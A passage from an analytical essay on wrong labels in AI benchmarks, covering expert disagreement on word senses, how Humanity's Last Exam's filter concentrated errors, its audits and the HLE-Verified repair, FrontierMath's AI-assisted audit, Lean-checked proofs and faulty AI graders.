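| Result for the flagged items | Items |
|---|---|
| Old label replaced | 211 |
| Old label kept | 96 |
| Removed because all three chose differently | 29 |
| Removed because at least two found the item unanswerable | 27 |

Some replacements correct clear mistakes. For example, the word "week" in a sentence about talks that had gone on "for the past week" had been labeled as seven days starting on a Sunday.

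On the 307 items that kept their old label or received a new one, GPT-5.5 matched the lexicographers 66% of the time and the old label matched them 31% of the time. Replacing the old labels with GPT-5.5's answers would therefore have improved this group but left about a third of it wrong. These figures apply only to items that GPT-5.5 variants had already disputed, and the highlighted senses may have influenced the lexicographers. The corrections raised GPT-5.5's score on the whole benchmark by 3.8 points, but they also raised the scores of two models that had no part in the flagging, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.8 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 3.3.

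The lexicographers often disagreed. All three gave the same answer for only 35.5% of the flagged items, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.54. When the team merged closely related senses, full agreement rose to 63.1% and kappa to 0.74. For example, the lexicographers disagreed on whether "fundamental insights" are far-reaching or concern basic principles, and one of them chose both senses. The benchmark omits that item, although all three agree once the two senses are merged.

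Merging senses tends to raise agreement however they are grouped, so the team also merged them at random into groups of the same sizes. Random merging raised kappa by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.20 for the real merger. The difference suggests that WordNet draws some distinctions too finely even for experts to apply consistently. If so, the question itself causes some of the disagreement.

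Philippov and colleagues argue that an audited benchmark needs "a defensible single label". A ranking has to score every model against the same key, and a reader should be able to check the reason for each answer. But they also released every lexicographer's choice and reasons, so anyone who rejects the two-vote rule can score the items differently. Three choices per item are still too few to show how experts in general would divide.

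### Whether models predict the spread

Many models assign a probability to each possible label, and researchers can compare these probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. Nie and colleagues did this for leading models of 2020, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The answers from their two groups of 100 people were about 0.06 apart on the SNLI items and 0.07 on the MNLI items. The best model was 0.22 from the human answers on SNLI. On MNLI, every model was more than 0.30 away, slightly worse than giving each label the same probability.

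The models answered correctly about 90% of the time on the items people agreed on most, but most models were correct less than 60% of the time on the items people agreed on least. Many of the remaining errors on these benchmarks were therefore on items that people disagreed about.

Those models are long out of date. The word-sense study tested current ones, but it measured how often a model agrees with an expert. When related senses were merged, the kappa between models and lexicographers was 0.81, about the same as among the lexicographers. With WordNet's original senses, it was 0.55, compared with 0.60 among the lexicographers.

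A model can match experts this well without predicting how they divide. Suppose 60% of experts choose one sense and 40% another. Two experts picked at random agree 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the more popular sense agrees with a random expert 60% of the time. But its answers don't show that 40% of experts would choose the other sense.

### More items or more raters

Estimating how people's judgments divide on an item takes many raters. If people are evenly split between two answers, a panel of five estimates the share choosing each answer with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a panel of 100. On a fixed budget, using more raters per item reduces the number of items that can be labeled.

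Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated this trade-off. They based a simulated crowd on real datasets, along with a model A that answers as the crowd does and a model B that gives partly scrambled answers. They then looked for the smallest number of human labels that would reliably show A to be better. At one of the heavier levels of scrambling, they found the following:

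| Dataset | What the score compares | Labels needed | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Most common answer | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments | Spread of answers (total variation) | 1,000 | 120 | About 8 |
| Chatbot safety | Most common answer | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot safety | Spread of answers (total variation) | 500 | 80 | About 6 |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, use these simulations to advise benchmark builders. Those who want to compare models with the majority's answer should generally use more items. Those who want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten raters per item, instead of the usual one to five, but may need only about 1,000 labels in all.

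I would be wary of a benchmark with eight comments. The simulation scrambles model B's answers at random, but a real model may fail mainly on sarcasm or on one dialect, and eight comments could easily include neither. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other patterns of error or test their advice on newly collected labels.

They also treated the ratings of different items as independent, although one person usually rates many items. A strict rater may be strict about every comment in a batch, so 20 labels from that person contain less information about people in general than labels from 20 different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, ran new simulations that account for this. For the toxic comments, where the same raters had labeled batches of 20, the number of labels needed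 to compare models with the majority's answer rose from 500 to 2,500.

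## Humanity's Last Exam: questions kept because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects, with about 41% of the questions in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. To find questions that models couldn't answer, they compared the models' answers with the question writers' own. A question could therefore qualify because it was hard or because the writer's answer was wrong.

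### How the organizers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) and supplied answers with rationales. About three quarters of the questions ask for a short exact answer, such as a number, and the rest are multiple choice. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone with an accepted question.

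Before submitting a question, the writer had to try it on several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o compared their answers with the writer's. An exact-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

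People with graduate degrees then reviewed these questions. According to their instructions, each question needed "an objectively correct, univocal answer", but a review would take only an estimated three to five minutes. Reviewers didn't have to check an answer if they lacked the background or would need more than five minutes to solve the problem. They rated each question mostly on its difficulty and how much revision it needed. In a second round, organizers and selected reviewers picked the best questions. Nobody but the writer had to work out the answer to a question that took longer than five minutes, and on a test this hard, that must be most of them.

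The paper describes the solutions as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". A short answer makes it easy to check whether a model matched the label, but checking the label itself can take a specialist hours. The organizers acknowledged the limits of their review and, after the release, offered a bounty for reports of major errors.

### Why the filter collects wrong labels

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and 5% of the labels are wrong. The models match 80% of the correct labels, so the filter removes 760 of the 950 correctly labeled questions. They match only 2% of the wrong labels, because a model seldom makes the same mistake as the question's writer, so the filter removes just 1 of the 50 mislabeled questions. The test is left with 190 correct labels and 49 wrong ones, which means about 20% of its labels are wrong.

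The better the models used as a filter, the larger this share becomes:

| Correct labels that models match | Correct labels left | Wrong labels left | Share of the test that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9.4% |
| 80% | 190 | 49 | 20.5% |
| 90% | 95 | 49 | 34.0% |
| 98% | 19 | 49 | 72.1% |

If the models could answer every sound question, only wrong labels would be left.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives the share of items with wrong labels among those that survive the filter as θ = πc/f, where π is the share of labels that are wrong before the filter, c is the share of wrong labels that survive it, and f is the share of all items that survive. In the example, θ = 0.05 × 0.98 / 0.239 = 0.205.

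For HLE, f was roughly 13,000/70,000, or 0.19. If nearly every wrong label survived, the filter multiplied the error rate by a little more than five, which would raise a 3% rate to about 16%. This estimate is rough because the 70,000 attempts probably include several tries at the same question. A writer who keeps changing a question until every model misses it may also stop at a version that contains a mistake.

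Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, using the 2026 relabeling by Volkov and colleagues to decide which original labels are wrong. By Guo's count, 11.1% of all the labels are wrong, compared with 28% for pictures that one widely used model misses and 61% for pictures that all 66 models trained on ImageNet's labels miss. Only 11% of that last group are correctly labeled pictures of a single object, the kind that the builder of a hard benchmark would want.

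Guo's counts imply that about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels matched none of the 66 models' answers, compared with less than 2% of the correct labels. A model is much less likely to give the same wrong answer as the label on an HLE question that asks for a number than to repeat a wrong ImageNet label, so a larger share of HLE's wrong labels should have survived its screening against models.

Careful checking after the filter may undo much of its effect on label errors. The ImageNet-A team collected web pictures that a model had misclassified, and people then selected the ones that clearly showed a single object. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet. The ImageNet-Hard team used a stricter filter and then removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels, but 32% of the pictures it took from ImageNet still have no correct label. HLE's reviewers had a harder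 job than either team, since a person can usually check a picture's label by looking at the picture.

### FutureHouse's audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Using its own agent and human experts, it found that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

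One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The label is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that theory predicts it would be a solid rather than a gas, and that it may be too reactive to count as noble. Published figures for the Earth's noble gases, including some from 2002, also omit it.

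The writer could reply that "noble gas" names a column of the periodic table, and that oganesson is in that column whatever its chemistry turns out to be. But an atom of oganesson lasts less than a millisecond, so the Earth contained none for almost all of 2002, and the answer depends on whether an absent element counts as the rarest. A chemist who considers only naturally occurring noble gases would answer radon. Because the question as stated has no single correct answer, the label is an error even if oganesson is defensible.

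Another item asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, "have been recorded feeding on". The options include nectar, fungus, and the pollen, leaves or aphids of particular New Zealand plants. The label is nectar. According to the rationale, several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar, and the New Zealand options must be wrong because nobody has ever found a snakefly there.

FutureHouse couldn't find those papers. A study of the stomachs of snakeflies and their relatives found aphids and occasionally pollen but no nectar, and a review of the wider group mentions nectar only for other insects. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the question asks whether anyone has *recorded* the behavior. A single report in an old journal would make the label true, and a failed search can't prove that no such report exists. FutureHouse conceded that the papers might exist.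 The rationale also has a flaw, since people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand around 1900, although the insects didn't become established.

Reviewers can settle some disputes by checking a document. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the label is one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant US pharmacy standard as applying that limit only to vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also noticed that AI research tools often repeat the one-hour answer, perhaps because of a misleading slide in a presentation on a state pharmacy board's website. The question writer may have relied on the same slide, in which case a model's agreement with the label would not be independent evidence for it.

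### The organizers' reply

Phan and colleagues answered the audit in later versions of their paper. They had audited two samples of 200 questions before the release. Students from leading US universities solved the questions in full, the question writers could respond to objections, and everyone discussed the questions until they agreed. The organizers used the first round to find and remove common kinds of imprecise question. In the second, they measured an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%, with a sampling margin of about five points.

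They then reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had proposed, and found a rate of about 18%. Flagging every question with at least one dissenting expert raised the rate to 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range.

A simple calculation shows how much the counting rule matters. Suppose three reviewers independently judge each label. Each rejects a wrong label 60% of the time and a correct one 10% of the time. If 15% of the labels are wrong, the two rules give these results:

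| Rule for flagging a label | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | All labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer rejects it | 94% | 27% | 37% |
| At least two reviewers reject it | 65% | 3% | 12% |

Neither rule gives the true figure of 15%. The stricter rule, which flags a label after a single objection, flags nearly all the wrong labels but also many correct ones.

Phan and colleagues give three arguments for their lower figure. The best is that a reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper, unknown to the others, that confirmed an answer. One expert's objection may therefore only reflect what that expert hasn't read. But a whole panel can also accept a label because nobody on it knows the paper that refutes it.

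They also point out that some questions come from the question writers' own experiments, so outsiders can't easily check the answers in the literature. These labels may well be right, but anyone who uses the benchmark has to take one person's word for it.

The remaining argument for the labels applies only to the quarter of questions that are multiple choice. The argument is that some of them ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for proof that an answer was true. If so, "nectar" might still be defensible as the best of the snakefly options. But the reviewers' instructions had asked for an objectively correct answer.

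Published evidence can also be wrong, out of date or about a slightly different question, and an agent or an expert can misread it, so conflict with the literature is an imperfect test of a label. Suppose 18% of the chemistry and biology labels are wrong, and FutureHouse found contrary evidence for nine tenths of those. FutureHouse would have reached its total of 29% if it also found contrary evidence for about 16% of the correct labels. Then 56% of the labels it flagged would be wrong, and replacing every flagged label would discard many correct ones. The two estimates could both be accurate, because one counts conflicts with published papers and the other counts objections that remained after discussion.

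*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, announces HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version of the benchmark for use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". If 15.4% of the labels are wrong and a model matches none of the wrong ones, that ceiling is about 85%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists the original HLE among its legacy evaluations and includes a set called HLE-Diamond in its current index, according to its methods guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

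### HLE-Verified

In February 2026 a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released a corrected edition of the whole benchmark. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they made it. Several of them belong to the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, which were among those they scored.

Outside experts first judged whether each question was clear and its answer correct, and several models attempted it eight times. Alibaba's own experts then confirmed an item only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound. If a faulty item looked repairable, two independent groups of experts each proposed a correction, models proposed others, and Alibaba's experts chose among these proposals or combined them. A repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test.

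| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as written | 668 | 26.7% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Many of the repairs in the second row fixed notation or changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 46% is not the share of labels that were wrong. The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many items had a faulty question or answer. The figures below cover text-only items.

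| Model | All items, original | All items, HLE-Verified | Items with a changed question or answer, original | Same items, HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

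Zhai and colleagues report gains of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the faulty items. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed items and 10 points on the whole set, which implies that changed items make up about 26% of the set. The ranking of the five models stayed the same.

These figures also imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged items, compared with 52.5% on the repaired ones. The other models did better on the repaired items too, though Gemini only slightly. The selection effect predicts this pattern, because a question easy enough for the models of 2024 to answer could get into HLE only if its label was wrong.

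Other explanations are possible. The unchanged items include the uncertain ones, some of which probably have wrong labels that lower the scores. The models' proposals may also have influenced the experts who made the repairs, as suggestions may have influenced ImageNet's annotators. The repairs don't appear to favor Alibaba in particular, since its Qwen model gained about as much as its rivals.

Some of the repairs can be accepted without relying on an expert's authority. One item asks for a formula for the dimension of a certain space in algebraic geometry. The recorded formula fails on small cases worked out by hand, and a short standard derivation gives n(n+1)/2. Anyone with the training can follow the derivation, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model suggested the repair.

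Another correction is easier to dispute. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the target model accepts or rejects. The question asks how often the target accepts a proposal if both are the same model. The original label was "less than 1", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers when they do the same calculation in different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who has tested this on real hardware might have good reason to keep the original answer. This may be one of the questions Phan and colleagues had in mind as drawing on hands-on experience, and the correction may have replaced a practical answer with a theoretical one.

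Wrong labels also distort measurements of overconfidence. Phan and colleagues reported that models often gave wrong answers on HLE with high confidence. But a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the label is wrong. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs.

### Suspending judgment on an item

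Zhai and colleagues suspend judgment on the 689 uncertain items, neither accepting the label as correct nor overriding it. Sextus did the same with disputed questions, but they do it only for particular items. They record why each item is uncertain and what kind of expert could resolve it. A particularist can accept this, because trusting some clear cases doesn't require having an opinion on every case.

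When a question has many possible answers, suspending the label is often better than overriding it. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a model's answer can be more likely to be right than the label and still probably be wrong. Failing to find papers about snakeflies and nectar is a reason to doubt the label, but it doesn't provide a replacement answer.

"Uncertain" can mean that experts disagree, that the question needs an unstated assumption, or that the team lacked the right specialist. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could judge corrections reliably. They marked the answers uncertain for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the engineering and humanities items that they hadn't confirmed in the first stage. Many of those labels may be correct, since a classicist might quickly confirm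 an answer that a team of chemists and mathematicians had to leave open.

Leaving out sound items can bias a comparison here, because the omitted items come disproportionately from certain fields. A score without them is less informative about those fields, and a model that is strong in the humanities loses some of its advantage. Zhai and colleagues argue that including a faulty item can bias a comparison, while leaving out a sound one mainly reduces coverage, which would be true if the omitted items were a random sample.

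Keeping the uncertain items in the total without deciding their answers shows how uncertain a model's score is. If a model answers half of the 1,811 confirmed and repaired items correctly, its true score on all 2,500 could be anywhere from 36%, if it is wrong on every uncertain item, to 64%, if it is right on all of them. A classicist who settled 100 of the uncertain items would narrow that range by four points, whichever way the answers went.

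## FrontierMath: an AI-assisted audit of mathematicians' answers

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam could skip checking an answer if it would take more than five minutes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, required expert reviewers to verify every answer in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. An AI-assisted audit in 2026 nevertheless found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems.

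### How mathematicians wrote the problems

Epoch built the benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that every problem had to be new and unpublished, and that a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. The answers are large whole numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A script then compares this answer with the mathematician's. In November 2024, none of the leading models solved more than 2% of the problems.

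The benchmark grew to 350 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains 50 research-level problems.

Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed a second time, and about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives the original estimate of the error rate as 7%, and attributes errors to a fatal ambiguity in the problem, a mistake in the answer key, or a fault in the script that checks answers. By then Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, but it allowed for 10% to be safe.

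These estimates include only the errors that somebody noticed. An error in a solution that takes a specialist two days is easy to miss, especially for a reviewer who follows the author's reasoning instead of solving the problem from scratch.

### From single fixes to a full audit

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems on which models had unfairly lost points. One had a faulty grader. Epoch regraded the old answers and found that five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other had a mistake in its wording, so regrading couldn't help. Epoch had every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4 try the corrected problem, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Epoch scores models on the 48 of 50 problems it keeps private, so each is worth about two percentage points.

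Epoch also found a wording mistake in a public sample problem. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as written. Models that make unrelated mistakes would almost never reach the same twelve-digit number, so when they agree on one that differs from the label, either the item is faulty or the models share a mistake. Epoch corrected the wording. Replacing the label with the models' answer would also have made the label match the wording, but the item would no longer have tested the problem its author intended.

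In May Epoch announced a review of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but waited for people to check them thoroughly before releasing new scores. Version 2 followed on June 12, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

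| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final count of 147 faulty problems is well above a third of 350, so the flags reported in May were incomplete. The hardest problems also seem to have been the hardest to repair, since Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

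Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". When only an exact answer counts, a small slip is enough to invalidate an item. For example, if a problem asks for the number of sets with some property and its author forgets the empty set, the label is off by one and every correct answer is marked wrong.

If the sample from 2024 had as many errors as the audit later found, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight. The problems Epoch added afterward may have been worse, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

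Epoch didn't name the flagging models in either announcement, or say how many labels it changed to a model's answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives such figures for another set of mathematics problems. An AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible errors, and the authors then revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and dropped 3. They corrected four more answers during later testing. Three of the new answers matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and in the fourth case both the label and the model had been wrong. This count leaves out cases where the model disagreed with a label that was right, so it doesn't show how often the model is right when it disagrees with a label.

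### Scores before and after

Epoch reports that all models scored higher on version 2 and ranked in a similar order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a new record on the index Epoch compiles from mathematics benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro set a record on version 1, with 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. Fable 5 is a newer model, so some of the difference is real progress, but the faulty problems could account for much of it. The audit left only 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged. A model that solved 87% of those and matched no faulty label would have scored 50% on version 1, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro may have solved fewer than 87% of the unchanged problems, since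 models can match the labels of badly worded problems, as they did on GSM8K.

The similar rankings show that version 1 was a fair test for ranking models, as in the earlier example of a company choosing between two models, where faulty items that both missed didn't change their order. But it was a very bad test of reliability, because a model that solved 90% of the sound problems and matched no faulty label would have scored 52% and seemed to fail 48% of the time instead of 10%.

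It also misled Epoch about which problems were too hard. In October 2025 Epoch pooled 127 runs of various models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%. Epoch estimated that more runs of the same models would never bring the total above 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of problems, that left about 20% out of reach. The 57% solved is almost the same as the share that later passed the audit unchanged. The two groups may not contain the same problems, but many of those that looked too hard were probably faulty.

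Epoch had given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and none was marked correct. A model will fail every time if it can't solve the problem, but also if it solves it correctly and the label is wrong. The two cases would produce different patterns of answers. If 100 attempts produce 100 different numbers, the model probably can't solve the problem, but if most of them produce the same number, someone should check the label.

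Version 2 can measure reliability better, though still imperfectly. A model that scores 87% on the 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 is marked wrong on about 37 of them. If 3% of the labels are still false, they could account for 8 or 9 of those errors.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it commissioned. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 and their solutions. No other AI developer had this access.

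This matters for the audit because a model trained on the solutions would repeat the false labels instead of flagging them. On ImageNet, checking only the disagreements missed any false label that the models repeated. This is less likely on FrontierMath, because a model that had not seen the answer would have to make the author's exact mistake to reach the same large number. Repairing the problems also carries a risk. If a problem can be read in two ways and the reviewer can see a model's answer, the reviewer may choose the reading that fits it. That model, and any others that read the problem the same way, would then gain a point.

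The false labels in version 1 can be used to check for memorization, like the wrong labels in MMLU. A model that had memorized the 237 solutions would have scored far above 57% on those problems. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on them, and 42% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the rest. GPT-5.2 Pro had earlier shown the same pattern, scoring 18% and 50%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Tier 4 sets contain only 28 and 20 problems and may differ in difficulty, so the scores can't rule out a small advantage, but they don't suggest wholesale memorization.

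An Anthropic model led the ranking after the audit, so the corrections didn't obviously favor OpenAI either. The audit would be more convincing if models from several companies flagged problems and reviewers didn't see the models' answers at first. That would also ease the worry that a model is correcting the same test used to justify trusting it.

### Arguments that others can check

When a model disagrees with a mathematician, it can supply a derivation for other mathematicians to check. A model that identifies a snake in a photo as a sidewinder may also be right, but its answer alone gives an annotator little evidence.

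If a mathematician follows the model's derivation and finds every step sound, the label must be rejected, whatever the model's record. Suppose a model is right on 50% of problems and the answer key on 95%, with independent errors and wrong answers that never match. When they disagree, the model has only about a 5% chance of being right, but a sound derivation overrides those odds. The repaired formula in HLE-Verified is an example, since anyone with the training could derive it again.

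A disagreement between two answers makes it easier to check the arguments behind them. This matters because FrontierMath's original reviewers also checked arguments, and they missed errors in two fifths of the problems. A reviewer with one solution doesn't know whether it contains a mistake. When two derivations lead to different answers, the reviewer knows that at least one is wrong or that they rest on different readings of the problem, and can compare intermediate results to find where they first differ. Working out small cases by computer can often help.

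FrontierMath scores only the final answer, so a model can earn the point by computing a few cases and guessing the pattern. If an answer guessed this way conflicts with the label, the reviewer has a reason to re-examine the label but no proof to check.

### A proof checker in place of the label

In September 2026 Epoch released *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark without an answer key. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that nobody had settled by August. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

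The checker, called Comparator, starts from a trusted copy of the conjecture. It compiles the model's proof in isolation and confirms that its statement and definitions are identical to those in the trusted copy, so the model can't redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial. It allows no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, which stops the model from assuming the result. Finally, it runs the proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each inference. Users of the benchmark still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says Lean surely has bugs but expects wrongly accepted proofs to be extremely rare.

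Chisholm would call this methodism, because a general rule decides every case and nobody needs to know any answers in advance. His objection that such rules are arbitrary is weak against Lean, because people can test its rules of inference on cases too plain to doubt.

An accepted proof is close to conclusive, but a failure may mean little. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures within a budget of $300 each, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all. A model may find the right idea but reach the budget limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the written proof was 18 pages long and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

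Someone also has to judge whether the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture. Suppose a programmer formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but leaves out "above 2". A model can disprove the Lean statement using 2 as a counterexample, and the checker will rightly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture will still be open.

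Real conjectures can be ambiguous too. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set. "Density" has several meanings in mathematics. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

For 50 of the 68 conjectures, Epoch used statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed each one. Epoch warned that errors may remain and sought further expert review. Comparing a short statement with the original problem takes much less work than checking a long proof, but people can still fall behind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the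 formal statements matched the original problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

### When the automatic judge is wrong

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong, even when the label is correct, if it fails to match the two. FrontierMath uses scripts to compare answers with labels. Other benchmarks accept free-form answers and have an AI judge do the comparison.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tested two judges on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The judges were Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's makers had trained to grade answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A mathematician first read all the problems twice, edited 647 and set aside 247 that an exact-answer judge couldn't score properly. The team calls the revised set Omni-MATH-2. Five leading models then answered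 the remaining 4,181 problems.

The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. Excluding cases where the benchmark was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case the label was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. These are equal for every n (when n is 4, both give 7). Omni-Judge rejected the answer because it contained a rounding function and the label didn't.

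Omni-Judge's errors changed the ranking, unlike the faulty problems in FrontierMath. Gemini 3 Pro moved up to first place when GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge. For three of the five models, Omni-Judge's scores were about 3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the easiest quarter of the problems and 7 to 12 points lower on the hardest. The other two models' overall scores barely changed.

Graders that follow fixed rules can be just as bad. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) reports an audit of 152 cases from three sets of physics problems, in which experts blamed the benchmark or the grader for 148 and the model for four. Grader errors were the main cause on the two sets with rule-based graders. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which selected questions because models failed them, most of the errors were in the benchmark, and corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from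 47% to 79%.

A capable judge can also follow the label too closely. Omni-MATH includes problems with missing images, and GPT-5 replied to 28 of them that it lacked the information to answer. All 28 replies were correct, but GPT-5 mini, the judge, marked them wrong.

In 14 of the 100 disputes that the mathematicians examined, the benchmark was at fault, and in 11 of those the label was wrong or incomplete. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The label lists four pairs, none with a number above 3. But 9 and 2 also work, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, which divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every valid pair. Omni-Judge accepted this answer, though for bad reasons. GPT-5 mini, which had been told to treat the label as correct, marked it wrong.

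## Medical diagnosis: expert readings and patient outcomes

A scan seldom proves a diagnosis, so radiologists usually can't settle a disagreement the way mathematicians can, by checking a derivation. But a biopsy, or the patient's health over the next few years, may show who was right. The same evidence can settle a dispute between a radiologist and an AI model.

### Scoring a test against a worse one

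Medical tests are scored on sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. To calculate both, researchers compare the test's results with labels from a reference standard, which is the best test or expert reading they have for determining who has the disease.

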